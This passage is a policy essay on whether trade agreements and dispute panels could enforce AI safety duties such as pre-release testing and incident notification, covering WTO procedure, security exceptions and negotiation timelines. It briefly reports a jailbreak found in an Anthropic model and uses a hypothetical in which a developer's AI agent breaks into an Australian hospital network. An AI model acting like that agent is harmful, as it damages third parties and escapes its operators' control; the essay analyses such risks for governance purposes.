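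Funding may matter more than the text of an agreement. Mexico has cut the budgets of its labour institutions, and the Trump administration has cut funding for groups that help workers bring cases. In Brookings' *Unfulfilled promises*, the president of the AFL-CIO calls for Mexico to agree to minimum funding levels. An AI safety duty would be vulnerable in the same way, since a government could keep its testing law but leave the testers without enough staff.

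### What could work for AI developers

Allowing complaints about a single workplace would suit frontier AI even better than it suits labour rights, because only a few companies develop the most capable models, while Mexico has thousands of factories. A government could complain about one developer's failure to test one model without having to prove that the other country's whole system was deficient.

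Evidence would be harder to find for AI safety violations than for labour violations. Dismissed workers know they have lost their jobs, and unions can help them file a petition. A developer's own employees are best placed to report a skipped safety test, but they may have signed confidentiality agreements and could lose valuable shares by speaking out. An AI version of the complaint process would need to let them complain anonymously and protect them from retaliation.

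The 45-day investigation could also carry over to an AI agreement, but only with changes. Mexico investigates its own workplaces, and its findings do not always settle the case. At Corporación de Occidente, it concluded that workers had not been denied their rights, yet the two governments later agreed on a plan to reinstate 12 dismissed workers with back pay or give them severance. A government would have a stronger reason to clear a leading AI developer that it considered a national asset. Outside evaluators would therefore need access to the model, and 45 days might be too short if they started from scratch.

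The penalty is the hardest feature to copy. It works on Mexican factories because many depend on American customers and their goods pass through customs. Frontier developers mostly sell access over the internet, so officials have no shipments on which to delay the final settlement of duties. A government could instead bar a developer from public contracts or suspend its right to sell to businesses. That might influence a small developer that depended on foreign customers, but large American and Chinese developers would be as hard to pressure this way as through a market ban.

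Demanding reform before signing has a similar limit. The United States could refuse a trade agreement to a country until it passed a law on testing frontier models, and a country that badly wanted the agreement might comply. Few governments could make the same demand of the United States or China. Most successes in the labour and environmental record, apart from South Korea's reforms, were in developing countries that wanted access to larger markets. Abman and colleagues found that the forest clauses had their strongest effects in tropical developing countries. The Montreal Protocol's trade bans also had the most influence on countries that mattered less to the problem.

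Data centres may be the closest match to the Mexican factories. A country that hosts large data centres running on American chips needs a continuing supply of those chips, much as a Mexican car parts factory needs American customers. The United States could require such a country to adopt safety rules before signing an agreement with it, and then suspend chip deliveries to a particular data centre if its operator let a developer train a frontier model without the required tests. This would help stop developers from moving risky training abroad, but it would not cover training in the United States or China.

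## Whether a dispute panel could deal with a breach of AI safety duties

Labour complaints have taken years to resolve, even with dismissed workers as witnesses. To see how an AI safety complaint might go, suppose the United States and Australia accept the two duties in the draft article considered earlier: independent testing of frontier models before release, and notice of serious incidents within 72 hours. An American developer then releases a model without testing whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. A month later, one of the developer's AI agents breaks into an Australian hospital network, and the US government learns of it but gives no notice. Australia wants to bring a case under a procedure like the WTO's.

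### How Australia would find out

Australia could learn of the skipped test only indirectly. Once the model is on sale, Australian testers can ask it for help with dangerous tasks. If it helps, they have reason to suspect that nobody tested it properly. But the developer might have run the test and released the model anyway, which the draft would allow.

Other companies could be good informants. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a new model from Anthropic. The US government knew of their report within three days of the model's release, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Outsiders cannot test a model that a company uses only internally, so a foreign government would have to rely on an employee to come forward.

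Arms control agreements have also depended on informants. Wasil and colleagues describe how an exile group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then visited and found that Iran had broken its obligations. A trade panel could receive a similar tip, but it would have no inspectors to send.

The hospital intrusion would be easier to notice because the hospital has its own computer logs, but those logs might not show that the intruder was an AI agent or which company ran it.

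### What it could prove

In a WTO dispute, the complaining government must first present enough evidence to make its claim credible. The easiest breach to prove would be a failure to pass a law that the agreement requires. If the United States had never required developers to test their models, Australia could show the panel the American statutes and would need no access to any model.

A breach based on a single skipped test would be harder to prove if the United States did have a testing law. The treaty duty binds the government, so Australia would have to show that American officials had failed to enforce the law, and most of the evidence would be in the regulator's and the developer's files. The notification claim would depend on when those officials learned of the intrusion, because the 72 hours start then.

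The panel could ask the United States for the files. If a government refuses such a request, the panel may infer that the missing information would have hurt its case, as the WTO's appeal body confirmed in 1999 in a dispute over Canadian aircraft subsidies. The panel could use such an inference to help settle whether a test took place, but not to determine how dangerous the model was.

Even people with full access to a model can disagree about how serious a safety problem is. After the Amazon report, Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but it says government testers also judged Fable 5's safeguards extremely strong. The US government had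 nevertheless considered the problem serious enough to cut off foreign access.

Anthropic attributed part of the difficulty to the lack of an agreed standard for judging "jailbreaks", techniques that get around a model's safeguards. It proposed scoring each one on four criteria: how much capability it gives a user, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Without an agreed scale, a panel would have to choose between the two governments' experts.

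### Who would judge, and how long it would take

The two governments would have 20 days to agree on three panellists, after which either could ask the WTO's director-general to choose them. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free trade, points out that most panellists have full-time jobs and fit disputes around them. A panel could appoint technical advisers, but many of the people best qualified to assess a frontier model work for its developer, for a competitor or for one of the governments in the dispute.

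The Cato Institute compared the WTO's deadlines with its record in 2019. The table adds two examples from the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), a summary of a members' meeting on 24 November.

| Stage | Time under the rules | What has happened in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 60 days before the complainant can ask for a panel | Brazil met the United States on 25 September 2026 and asked for a panel two months later |
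| Creation of the panel | At the second meeting that considers the request | The United States blocked Brazil's first request, as the rules allow |
| Panel report | No more than nine months after the panel's creation | 12 to 37 months in the ten latest cases in 2019 |
| Adoption of the report | Within 60 days, unless someone appeals | China and Türkiye postponed a decision on a July 2026 report until 17 December |
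| Compliance | Normally no more than 15 months | 11.5 months on average where an arbitrator set the period |

The 60 days, the range for panel reports and the average compliance period add up to about 25 to 50 months. A dispute between South Korea and the United States over washing machines took more than four years from the first request for consultations to the end of the compliance period. In that time, the developer in the Australian case would probably have replaced the untested model several times.

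### What Australia could win

If Australia won, the United States would have to start requiring the missing tests. It would not have to pay for the damage to the hospital, because trade remedies generally don't compensate for past harm. A government that complies by the deadline usually faces no penalty for the time it was in breach.

If the United States still did nothing, Australia could ask for permission to retaliate by an amount equivalent to its lost trade. Suppose the intrusion cost Australia $2 billion, and the American developer took $10 million a year in sales from Australian AI companies because it saved money by skipping tests (both figures are invented). Australia would be allowed to retaliate by about $10 million a year. The $2 billion would count only if Australia could show that it was also a loss of trade benefits under the agreement.

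A dispute over online gambling shows how little a small country can gain from winning a case. Antigua and Barbuda successfully challenged American restrictions on foreign gambling websites. It asked for the right to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, but in 2007 the WTO's arbitrators allowed $21 million. They let Antigua retaliate by suspending protection for American copyrights and other intellectual property, since tariffs on American goods would have hurt its own consumers. The United States kept its restrictions.

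Hoekman, Mavroidis and Saluste (2020) explain in *Informing WTO Reform* that the rules oblige the losing government to comply, but that in practice governments can "buy their way out" by accepting retaliation. This is tolerable for a tariff because the retaliation roughly matches the harm to the other country's exporters, who can start selling again when the tariff ends. If the breach involved a model that could help kill large numbers of people, the retaliation would bear no relation to the harm. Compliance might also come too late if the developer had already published the model's weights, because nobody could recall the copies.

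### Deterrence and a faster procedure

Supporters of enforceable safety duties can reply that the threat of retaliation matters more than retaliation itself. Governments dislike losing cases, and exporters who fear tariffs on their own products may press a government to comply. In Mexico, most labour cases were settled before a panel ruled. The WTO's director-general also sees settlement as a strength of the system. EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*, a WTO release from 2026, reports that in two years members had brought 22 new cases, adopted five panel reports without an appeal and settled eight other disputes themselves.

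However, deterrence depends on both the size of a threat and how likely it is to be carried out. If the United States thought Australia had a one in four chance of proving its case, the expected cost of $10 million in annual retaliation would be $2.5 million a year, starting several years later. That is very little compared with the value of a lead in AI.

Negotiators could write larger penalties into an AI agreement, such as a fixed sum for each breach or a share of the developer's revenue, but they have set fixed sums cautiously in the past. CAFTA-DR, the agreement used in the labour case against Guatemala, capped the annual payment for a labour breach at $15 million, adjusted for inflation.

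A fast inspection might help more than a large penalty. An illustrative procedure could work as follows:

1. Within 24 hours of a complaint, the developer's government orders it to preserve the model, its test results and the relevant logs.
2. Within three days, evaluators from a standing list get access to the model on the developer's premises.
3. Within two weeks, they report whether the developer carried out the required tests and whether the model has any of the listed capabilities.
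4. If they find a breach, the developer's government suspends the model's release until the developer has corrected it. A panel hears any objections afterwards.

Arms control offers precedents for inspections. Wasil and colleagues write that the first START treaty let the United States and Russia inspect suspect sites at short notice and keep inspectors permanently at certain facilities. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a member to request a "challenge inspection" of another. But no government requested one in the convention's first 25 years, which suggests that governments hesitate to use such powers.

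Inspections can also stop when relations deteriorate. Russia halted inspections under New START, a later nuclear treaty, in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States rejected a verification scheme for the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about companies' confidential information, and AI developers would have similar concerns. A fast procedure is therefore realistic between allies such as Australia and the United States, but between rivals it would work only as long as both wanted it to.

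### Appeals into the void

A government that loses a WTO dispute can avoid compliance more easily, by appealing to an Appellate Body that has no members to hear the appeal. The body has seven seats and needs three members to hear a case. *U.S. Refusal to Appoint Members* (2020) explains that the United States refused to fill vacancies, and that only one member remained after two members' terms expired on 10 December 2019. The last member's term ended in November 2020.

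Governments can still file appeals even though nobody can hear them. Other members cannot adopt the panel's report while an appeal is pending, so the loser is not bound to comply and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void". The director of the WTO's legal affairs division said in September 2026 that there had been 25 such appeals, including four in the past year, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). Other counts are higher.

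The United States has filed many of these appeals itself, according to the law firm Aceris Law. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States filed another in February 2026, after a panel ruled on tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act in a case brought by China. The United States could respond to a Chinese complaint about AI safety in the same way.

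Hoekman and colleagues write that, in the negotiations that created the WTO, the United States pushed for strict deadlines and near-automatic rulings that the losing side could not block. It did so after other governments had repeatedly blocked reports in its favour.

On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body on behalf of 132 members. It was the group's 102nd attempt, and the United States refused again. American officials argue that the body created rights and obligations that governments had never accepted, and cite 56 examples. Members are discussing reforms, including making panel reports final, but had not agreed on any by late November.

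Some WTO members have set up a substitute for the defunct Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). They agree to send appeals in their disputes with one another to binding arbitration. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists the participants as of March, including China, the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Australia. The arrangement covers 61 WTO members, counting the EU's member countries separately. Its arbitrators had resolved only two appeals by then, though the members' promise not to appeal to the Appellate Body may also have encouraged settlements.

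The United States, India and South Korea have not joined the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. According to *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*, the United States thinks the arrangement repeats the Appellate Body's overreach, while India objects that an agreement among only willing members undermines decision-making by consensus. If WTO rules included an AI safety duty, Britain could obtain a binding ruling against China for a breach, but neither country could count on obtaining one against the United States.

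Some governments outside the arrangement accept panel rulings. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis, 2024) gives examples from 2020 to 2022 of governments choosing not to appeal, appealing to arbitration, and appealing into the void. But a government can decide whether to appeal after it has seen the ruling, so it is most likely to accept the rulings that harm its interests least.

### Panels under free trade agreements

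An AI safety duty would more likely be part of a free trade agreement than a WTO agreement, and free trade agreements usually have their own panels. The USMCA, for example, has no appeal stage, so the losing party cannot block a ruling by appealing to a body that is unable to hear the case, as it can at the WTO.

Governments seldom use these panels. By Hoekman and colleagues' count, governments brought more than 600 disputes to the WTO between 1995 and mid-2020. Over a similar period, general dispute panels under NAFTA, the USMCA's predecessor, issued only three rulings, all by 2001. Mexico later tried to bring a case about sugar, but the United States held up the appointment of panellists.

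The USMCA made panels harder to block, and its general panels had issued five rulings by the end of 2024, not counting those on individual Mexican workplaces. Compliance has varied. Mexico lost a case about genetically modified maize in December 2024 and withdrew the measures within about two months. The United States lost a case about how to count North American parts in cars and had not changed its approach two years later. An agreement can therefore guarantee a final ruling but not compliance by its most powerful member, which in North America is also the country with the leading AI developers.

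The United States and China have no free trade agreement, so neither could take the other to such a panel.

### What the security exception allows

Even a panel with final authority may have to leave part of a case undecided if a government invokes national security. The GATT security exception, as reprinted by the Jean Monnet Program, lets a government take the security measures it considers necessary if they relate to nuclear materials, relate to arms or supplies for the military, or are taken in wartime or another "emergency in international relations".

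Russia – Traffic in Transit was the first dispute in which a WTO panel ruled on how far it could review that judgment, according to Mayer Brown's *WTO Issues Ruling in Russia* (2019). Ukraine complained that Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing Russian territory to Central Asia. Russia replied that the panel lost jurisdiction once Russia invoked the exception. The panel rejected that argument and divided the decision between itself and the government invoking the exception.

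| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Was there a war or an emergency in international relations? | The panel, from the facts |
| What are the country's essential security interests? | The government, in good faith |
| Was the measure necessary to protect them? | The government, if the measure has a plausible connection to those interests |

According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the panel defined an emergency to include armed conflict and "heightened tension or crisis". It found that relations between Russia and Ukraine had met this description since 2014 and that the restrictions were plausibly connected to the emergency, so Russia won. *Separating the political from the economic*, an analysis published by the London School of Economics, calls the last part of this reasoning circular and argues that the panel should have examined Russia's restrictions more strictly.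 It still predicts that the ruling will help later panels review abuses of the exception.

The next major test began in 2018, when the United States imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, saying that imports threatened its national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye brought separate cases, and in December 2022 the panels ruled against the United States in all four. They accepted that global excess steel capacity was a concern, but did not think it had created international tensions serious enough to count as an emergency.

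The US government immediately rejected the rulings. It said that WTO panels had no authority to second-guess a member's security decisions and that it would not remove the tariffs because of these disputes. In January 2023, it appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case. This left the rulings, which had taken the panels about four years to reach, without legal effect.

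Panels under newer trade agreements may have even less to review. The USMCA's security exception covers any measure a government considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, not only measures taken in listed situations. A panel could probably still ask whether the government was acting in good faith, but it could not reject the defence just because there was no emergency.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

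The US government has already treated frontier models as a security matter. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Anthropic gave the less restricted Mythos 5 only to a small group of partners for cyber defence. On 12 June, the government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff.

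Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. The company understood that the order followed a report of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It argued that applying the same standard to other developers would stop almost all new releases, but it supported letting governments block unsafe models through a transparent legal process.

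In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the letter most likely relied on a 2018 export control law that lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence. The department had often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but never so broadly. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic trained an additional safeguard. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. These commitments resemble the two duties in the Australian example, but Anthropic made them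 only to its own government.

If the EU had challenged the suspension at the WTO, it would first have had trouble finding a rule that the United States had broken. The GATT's limits on export bans cover only goods. The WTO's rules on services mainly protect foreign companies that want to sell in a country, and do little for foreign customers whose supplier's government cuts them off.

If the EU had found a suitable rule, the United States would almost certainly have invoked the security exception. The EU would have had a good reply under the 2019 and 2022 rulings, because the discovery of a jailbreak is not an emergency in relations between Washington and Brussels. The United States might have argued instead that a model able to find and exploit software vulnerabilities was a military supply. That argument would have been weak for Fable 5 but more plausible for Mythos 5. The United States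 could also have used its right to withhold information to keep the report from the panel.

The legal arguments would not have mattered, because the suspension lasted 18 days and the EU would normally have had to wait 60 before asking for a panel. Had the restrictions continued and the EU won, the United States could have blocked the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal.

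EU politicians responded by talking about depending less on American technology. *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (Kerry, 2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, calling the suspension "another wake-up call". Kerry wants the United States to include trusted partners in safety reviews of leading models through the international network of AI safety institutes.

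The suspension was an action a government took in the name of safety. A breach of an AI safety duty would more often be a failure to act, such as not testing a model or not reporting an incident. The right to withhold information could protect such a failure too, because a full incident report might reveal what the model could do and which defences had failed.

That defence becomes more convincing as models become more dangerous. A government would struggle to argue that testing a customer service chatbot threatened its essential security interests. It could make a much better case for secrecy about a model that can attack power grids or help design biological weapons, especially if its armed forces or intelligence agencies used the model. If governments treat frontier models as security matters, panels will be least able to examine the systems most likely to cause mass harm.

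Negotiators could reduce this problem for incident notification. An agreement could require a short warning naming the affected systems and the steps needed to protect them, and could state that the security exception does not excuse a failure to send it. The government sending the warning could withhold the model's name and the details of its capabilities. Australia would then know to secure its hospitals, even if no panel ever saw the model.

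## Whether trade negotiations are fast enough and include the right countries

A treaty duty to send a short warning about an AI incident might take up half a page, but governments would still have to negotiate and ratify it. It would do little unless the countries with the leading AI developers took part. The quickest digital agreement has had a few small members, while agreements among larger economies have taken years.

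### Four timetables

| Negotiation | Talks began | Text | In force | Start to text | Start to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO e-commerce agreement | January 2019 | July 2024 | Mid-2027 (target) | 66 months | About 101 months |
| Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) | March 2010 | October 2015 | December 2018, without the United States | 67 months | 105 months |
| DEPA | May 2019 | June 2020 | January 2021 | 13 months | 20 months |
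| ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) | September 2023 | November 2026 | May 2027 (expected) | 38 months | 44 months |

The text dates for DEPA and DEFA are when they were signed, and the dates for the other two are when negotiators finished or published the text.

Twelve countries signed the TPP in February 2016, but President Trump withdrew the United States, its largest member, in January 2017, before it took effect. The other eleven suspended 22 of its provisions, most of which the United States had wanted, and brought the rest into force as the CPTPP.

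DEPA was fast because Chile, New Zealand and Singapore already agreed on most of it and had no tariffs to bargain over. Its AI clause also requires them only to make an effort. Three governments negotiating a firm duty to test frontier models would have to settle every definition in the draft article considered earlier, so they would probably need at least 13 months.

DEFA is a more realistic guide for a larger group. It is the first legally binding digital agreement among the Southeast Asian states, and it covers AI along with data flows, payments and cybersecurity (Cepeda 2026, *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*). It takes effect on 13 May 2027, 180 days after signature. Singapore's deputy prime minister named digital payments, business identities and electronic trade documents as possible first projects, so AI does not seem to be an early priority.

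### How one country can block a WTO agreement

About 90 WTO members took part in the e-commerce talks. In February 2025, supporters of the finished text first asked the full membership to add it to the WTO's rules.

The *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* includes an Annex 4 for agreements that bind only the members that accept them. However, members can add an agreement to the annex "exclusively by consensus", which a footnote defines as no member present formally objecting. A single government can therefore block an agreement that would not bind it.

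India, one of the main objectors, argues that trade agreements need the consent of the whole membership, according to the Greek news site Insider, which draws on Reuters. Some of the resistance has little to do with the agreement's content. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that Pakistan said it had no problem with the substance. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) notes that a group of African, Caribbean and Pacific countries says nothing positive about partial agreements, although two thirds of its members have joined one on investment. An AI safety agreement could meet the same resistance even if nobody objected to safety testing.

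WTO members may vote on many other matters when consensus fails, though they hardly ever do, but the word "exclusively" rules out a vote on Annex 4. Every member would have to accept a change to that rule, including those that use it to block agreements. *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (Naidu, 2026) examined proposals from Argentina, the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States to make it easier to add agreements, and found that all of them would need acceptance by every member. Members can adopt an official interpretation of WTO rules by a three-quarters majority, but they may not use one to get around the amendment procedure.

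### The e-commerce agreement since March 2026

The supporters decided to go ahead without the annex. At the WTO's ministerial conference in Cameroon on 28 March 2026, 66 members adopted interim arrangements. Once 45 members have ratified the agreement, it will take effect among those that have ratified it. The 66 account for about 70 per cent of world trade, according to *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements*, by Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade. A 67th member had joined by June.

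At the same conference, members failed to renew a much simpler commitment, the ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions such as downloads, which they first adopted in 1998. Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial* notes that the ban had also lapsed in 1999 and members took two years to restore it. This time, it had still not been restored in October, when the WTO's General Council met for two days without making any concrete decisions (McLoone, 2026, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*).

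The interim arrangements have also caused a dispute. In July, India and Pakistan asked on what basis the participants could have the WTO's director-general hold their ratifications and its staff support the agreement, including in disputes. The United States and Brazil, which normally support agreements among only some WTO members, also questioned the agreement's status, and the United States said it was "not a WTO agreement". The participants answered India's questions in writing in September.

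Ratification is also taking time. The Singaporean ambassador who helps lead the group called mid-2027 "an ambitious but feasible target" for the agreement to take effect (WTO, *Members discuss preparations to bring E-Commerce Agreement into force by mid-2027*). Switzerland, a strong supporter, opened a public consultation in October that runs until 28 January 2027, according to a government announcement reproduced by Ziegler (2026) in *WTO*.

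The agreement would do little for AI safety even if it took effect on schedule. The convenors' factsheet lists provisions on electronic signatures, invoices, spam, personal data and cybersecurity, but does not mention AI. The talks began almost four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and when the text was published, AI had been left for a future round of negotiations.

### Other ways to change WTO rules

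Governments could try to amend an existing WTO agreement instead. If members do not reach consensus within 90 days, a two-thirds majority can send most amendments to all members for acceptance. An amendment that alters members' rights or obligations takes effect once two thirds of members (111 of the current 166) have accepted it, but it binds only those that have accepted. India could not block a safety duty under this procedure, but the United States and China could each decline to be bound. The procedure is also slow. In December 2005, members adopted an amendment to ease poorer countries' access to medicines, and it did not take effect until January 2017.

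The WTO's services agreement, in which each government keeps a list of its own commitments, is a more promising route. In the 1990s, a group of governments wrote a common set of rules for regulating telecommunications, and each participant added them to its list. The rules require, among other things, a regulator that is independent of the telephone companies. The United States accepted them in the original negotiation, and China accepted them when it joined the WTO in 2001. The rules were enforceable minimum duties, and the United States won a case against Mexico under them in 2004. A common set of rules for frontier AI could work in the same way, and it would suit models that developers sell as an online service.

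Other members can still cause delays by objecting to changes in a government's list. India and South Africa held up a later set of rules on services regulation until early 2024. The telecommunications rules took almost three years to negotiate, even though governments had a commercial reason to want them: they opened foreign markets. Under a frontier AI paper, the United States and China would have to accept obligations without an obvious gain in sales.

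### How far AI could advance in the meantime

METR, an American research organisation, measures AI progress by the length of tasks that models can complete, defined as the time a skilled person would need to do them. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that this length was doubling about every four months, for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. METR had earlier estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, using a 50 per cent success rate.

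The table applies both rates to the negotiations, starting with a model that can complete a one-hour task. For example, DEFA's 44 months contain 11 four-month doublings, so the task length grows from one hour to 2¹¹, or 2,048, hours.

| Period | Months | Task length if it doubles every four months | Task length if it doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEPA, start to signature | 13 | 9.5 hours | 3.6 hours |
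| DEPA, start to entry into force | 20 | 32 hours | 7 hours |
| DEFA, start to entry into force | 44 | 2,048 hours, about a working year | 78 hours, about two working weeks |
| WTO e-commerce, start to text | 66 | About 93,000 hours, or 46 working years | About 690 hours, or four working months |

The trend may not continue. Nobody knows what a 46-year task would be, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tests. The tests also consist largely of software work, so they are at best an indirect guide to whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. That ability could improve faster or slower than software skills.

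Even at the slower rate, a model that could do an hour's work when the DEFA talks began would have a successor that could do two weeks' work by the time the agreement took effect. If negotiators had defined a dangerous model by the capabilities models had when talks began, the definition would be badly out of date before it bound anyone.

### Whether annexes can keep up

Supporters can reply that a slow treaty matters less if a committee can update its annexes quickly, as Kushe and Mugdha propose.

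The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent, because its members can tighten the limits on a chemical that the treaty already controls without ratifying the change. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries present and a majority of the others. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, six months after the formal notice. Members have used the procedure repeatedly. The original treaty required developed countries to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by the end of the 1990s. In 1990, members changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

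Adding a new chemical is harder, because it requires an amendment that binds only the countries that ratify it. Members agreed in 2016 to control hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants that warm the climate, but the United States did not ratify the amendment until 2022. Similarly, members of an AI treaty might quickly lower the biology test score at which a model counts as dangerous, but need an amendment to cover a new kind of danger.

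Trade committees have narrower powers, and they decide by consensus. These examples show the range:

- The CPTPP's commission may change the rules that determine where a product was made, speed up tariff cuts and revise the lists of government purchases open to foreign firms. Each country must still complete any legal steps that its own law requires. The commission's most prominent decision so far has been to admit the United Kingdom.
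- The council that oversees the EU's trade agreement with the UK can amend some of its technical rules directly. It did so in December 2023, about two weeks after a proposal from the European Commission, to postpone stricter rules on the origin of electric car batteries. Without the change, many electric cars would have faced a 10 per cent tariff from 1 January.
- The WTO's Information Technology Agreement removes tariffs on a list of products. Participants finished the original list in 1996 and the first major expansion in 2015. Panama asked to join the expansion in November 2026, as the WTO's *Panama submits request to join Expansion of the Information Technology Agreement* (2026) announced.

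The battery decision is evidence that a trade committee can act faster than AI models change. But both sides wanted to protect their car industries, the deadline was fixed, and the change relaxed a rule. A committee asked to tighten a testing requirement would face objections from the country whose developer was closest to failing it. Without shared urgency, changes can be slow, as they were for the information technology list.

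The United States and China would be unlikely to accept a voting rule like the Montreal Protocol's if other members could outvote them on AI. Negotiators could require the consent of both, much as the protocol requires majorities in two groups of countries. Objections from smaller members would then not block changes to the annex, but a disagreement between the United States and China still could.

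Periodic review is weaker still, because it only starts another negotiation. The e-commerce agreement provides for regular reviews, and its members may revisit the ban on customs duties after five years. Anything that doubles every four months would double 15 times in those five years.

### Which agreements include the leading developers

The leading frontier developers have their headquarters in the United States and China. The table also includes France and Canada, which have smaller developers, and the UK, which has smaller developers and much of Google DeepMind, an important part of an American one. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP) is a large Asia-Pacific trade agreement.

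| Country | Examples of developers | WTO | USMCA | CPTPP | RCEP | DEPA | WTO e-commerce agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| China | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI | Yes | No | Applied in 2021 | Yes | Applied in 2021 | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| France | Mistral | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes, through the EU |
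| Canada | Cohere | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Applied in 2022 | Yes |

"Yes" in the last column means that a government supports the interim arrangements, since the agreement is not yet in force.

Of these agreements, only the WTO's main ones bind both the United States and China. The new e-commerce agreement does not, because China joined the interim arrangements and the United States stayed out. The WTO is therefore the only one of these venues that includes the right members for an AI safety agreement, but any of its other 164 members can block a new agreement from entering its rules.

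Besides the WTO agreements, the United States and China have the "phase one" agreement, which they signed in January 2020 to end an earlier round of their tariff dispute. It took effect within a month. It contains firm duties on intellectual property and forced technology transfer, so the two governments can put regulatory commitments in a bilateral treaty. But it has no independent panel to rule on disputes. If officials cannot settle a complaint, the complaining government may suspend some of its own obligations, and the other may withdraw from the agreement if it thinks the complaint was made in bad faith. The economist Chad Bown calculated that China bought less than 60 per cent of the American exports it had promised to buy in 2020 and 2021.

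That makes a bilateral agreement faster than a WTO agreement but leaves enforcement to the two rivals, as in their current talks outside any treaty. A WTO obligation might not be much more binding, because the United States wants to weaken panels' power to review security measures. Naidu describes an American proposal for an official interpretation under which a panel would only take note of a security defence. If three quarters of WTO members adopted it, either government could call a frontier model a security matter and end the panel's review.

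### What a smaller group could do

Supporters of smaller agreements can argue that large ones have often grown from them. The TPP developed from a 2005 agreement between Brunei, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore, and DEPA has expanded to include South Korea. But the United States joined the TPP talks, shaped the text and then left, which weakens this argument.

A group of countries that includes neither the United States nor China could still have some influence over American and Chinese developers, since companies must obey the law in every country where they do business. The EU has gone furthest, with an AI Act that requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office, wherever they are based. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025. Meta refused to sign, xAI signed only the chapter on safety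 and security, and no major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

Other countries could build on this as buyers of AI. Australia, Canada, Japan and the EU, for example, could require the same test results from any developer seeking a government contract, and agree to share the incident reports they receive. This would be easier than banning imports from countries that fall short, because a government can set conditions for its own purchases without closing the whole market. It would also let Australia learn about an American developer's agent without relying on the US government. However, developers could still keep their most dangerous models for internal use or for customers at home.

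Kushe and Mugdha suggest benefits that could attract members, including access to computing power and advance notice of export controls on chips. Most countries in such a group would have few advanced chips to offer, so these promises would be worth much more if the United States made them.

Countries that host data centres could require operators to report large training runs and to refuse developers that had not done the required tests. A host that did this alone might lose business to its neighbours, so hosts have good reason to act together. DEFA could provide a framework in Southeast Asia, since it lets countries start a project when they are ready and others join later. However, the hosts would control only a small part of the world's computing capacity. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI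 supercomputers it had identified, and China about 15 per cent. Most hosts also buy their chips from American companies, under rules that the US government can change.

In theory, the countries that supply the chip industry have the most leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Japanese companies make other essential equipment and chemicals, and Taiwan and South Korea produce most of the world's advanced processors and memory. If these countries' governments allowed exports only to countries with adequate safety rules, both the United States and China would have to take those rules into account. The exporting governments would need to justify the restrictions under the WTO's exceptions, because the GATT generally forbids export bans on goods.

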